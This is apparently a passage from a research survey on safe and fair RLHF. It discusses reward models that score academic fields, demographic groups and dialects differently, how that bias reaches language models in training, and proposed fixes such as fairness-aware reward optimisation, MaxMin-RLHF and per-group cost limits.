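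An organisation that uses somebody else's finished model can test it for safety, but if the model fails, the test doesn't provide a safer one. *Conformal Policy Control* points out that Seldonian algorithms can certify the models they return but can't regulate an existing model from elsewhere. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes each response.

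### Reward models that treat groups differently

The reward model may also be unfair. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading reward models on 2,000 papers from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science. Each model scored a paper's real abstract as a response to a request to write one. They argued that a fair reward model should give every field about the same average score, since experts had written all the abstracts.

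Each reward model gave significantly different average scores to the two fields in at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs. Five of the other seven models had a pattern of scores very similar to that of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the top-ranked model in the study, which suggests a common cause.

This is weaker evidence of unfair treatment than it seems. Abstracts from different fields may differ in clarity, and an academic field isn't a protected attribute. More importantly, a difference in averages may not affect training. HC-RLHF, for example, generates two responses to each prompt and compares their scores, so if the reward model gives every response about economics two extra points, the points cancel out.

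Training can pass a reward model's bias on to a language model when the bias changes which response scores higher. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave a recent reward model identical responses to pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. The scores were systematically higher when the prompt described a white or male person. That difference alone could cancel out in training, but the reward model also gave higher scores to responses tailored to the person in the prompt. Training on these scores would therefore reward a language model for answering people differently because of their race or sex.

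In the University of Virginia master's thesis *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models*, Song (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, to test whether a reward model's bias carries over during RLHF. The experiment showed that this bias can spread to the language model, but not that every gap in the benchmark would.

Dialect bias is harder to correct. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found little African American Language in the training data of the reward models it examined. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that every reward model it tested scored one dialect higher on some topics and lower on others. Adding a fixed number of points for one dialect would therefore narrow some gaps and widen others.

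Several researchers have tried to build fairness into the reward model. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) limit how much the reward model's agreement with people's preferences may differ between groups. They tested three versions of this limit on three small language models, using questions that invite stereotypes, such as who is better at maths when the text doesn't say. All nine combinations of limit and model reduced the measured bias. In the best result, one model's bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8, while its accuracy fell by less than one point.

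Choi and colleagues also offer a theorem on how fairness carries over from the reward model to the language model. It guarantees only that the language model will be no less fair than one trained with an ordinary reward model, apart from an error term that depends partly on the size of the smallest group. Their experiments used the reward model to choose among answers directly, so they don't test what happens after reinforcement learning. The workshop paper *Idea* reports smaller disparities after reinforcement learning with a reward model whose scores reveal less about sensitive categories.

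A single reward model may also mostly reflect the majority's preferences. MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group, then improves results for whichever group is worst off. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz find in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority, and they propose letting the groups' reward models share part of what they learn.

HC-RLHF could also set a separate cost limit for each group, as Seldonian algorithms do elsewhere. But with these limits, a constant error in the cost model doesn't cancel out. If the model scores every response to group B two points too low, the language model can pass group B's test even though its true average cost for that group is nearly two points above the limit. To detect this, the developer would need people to label responses to prompts from each group, including the smallest.
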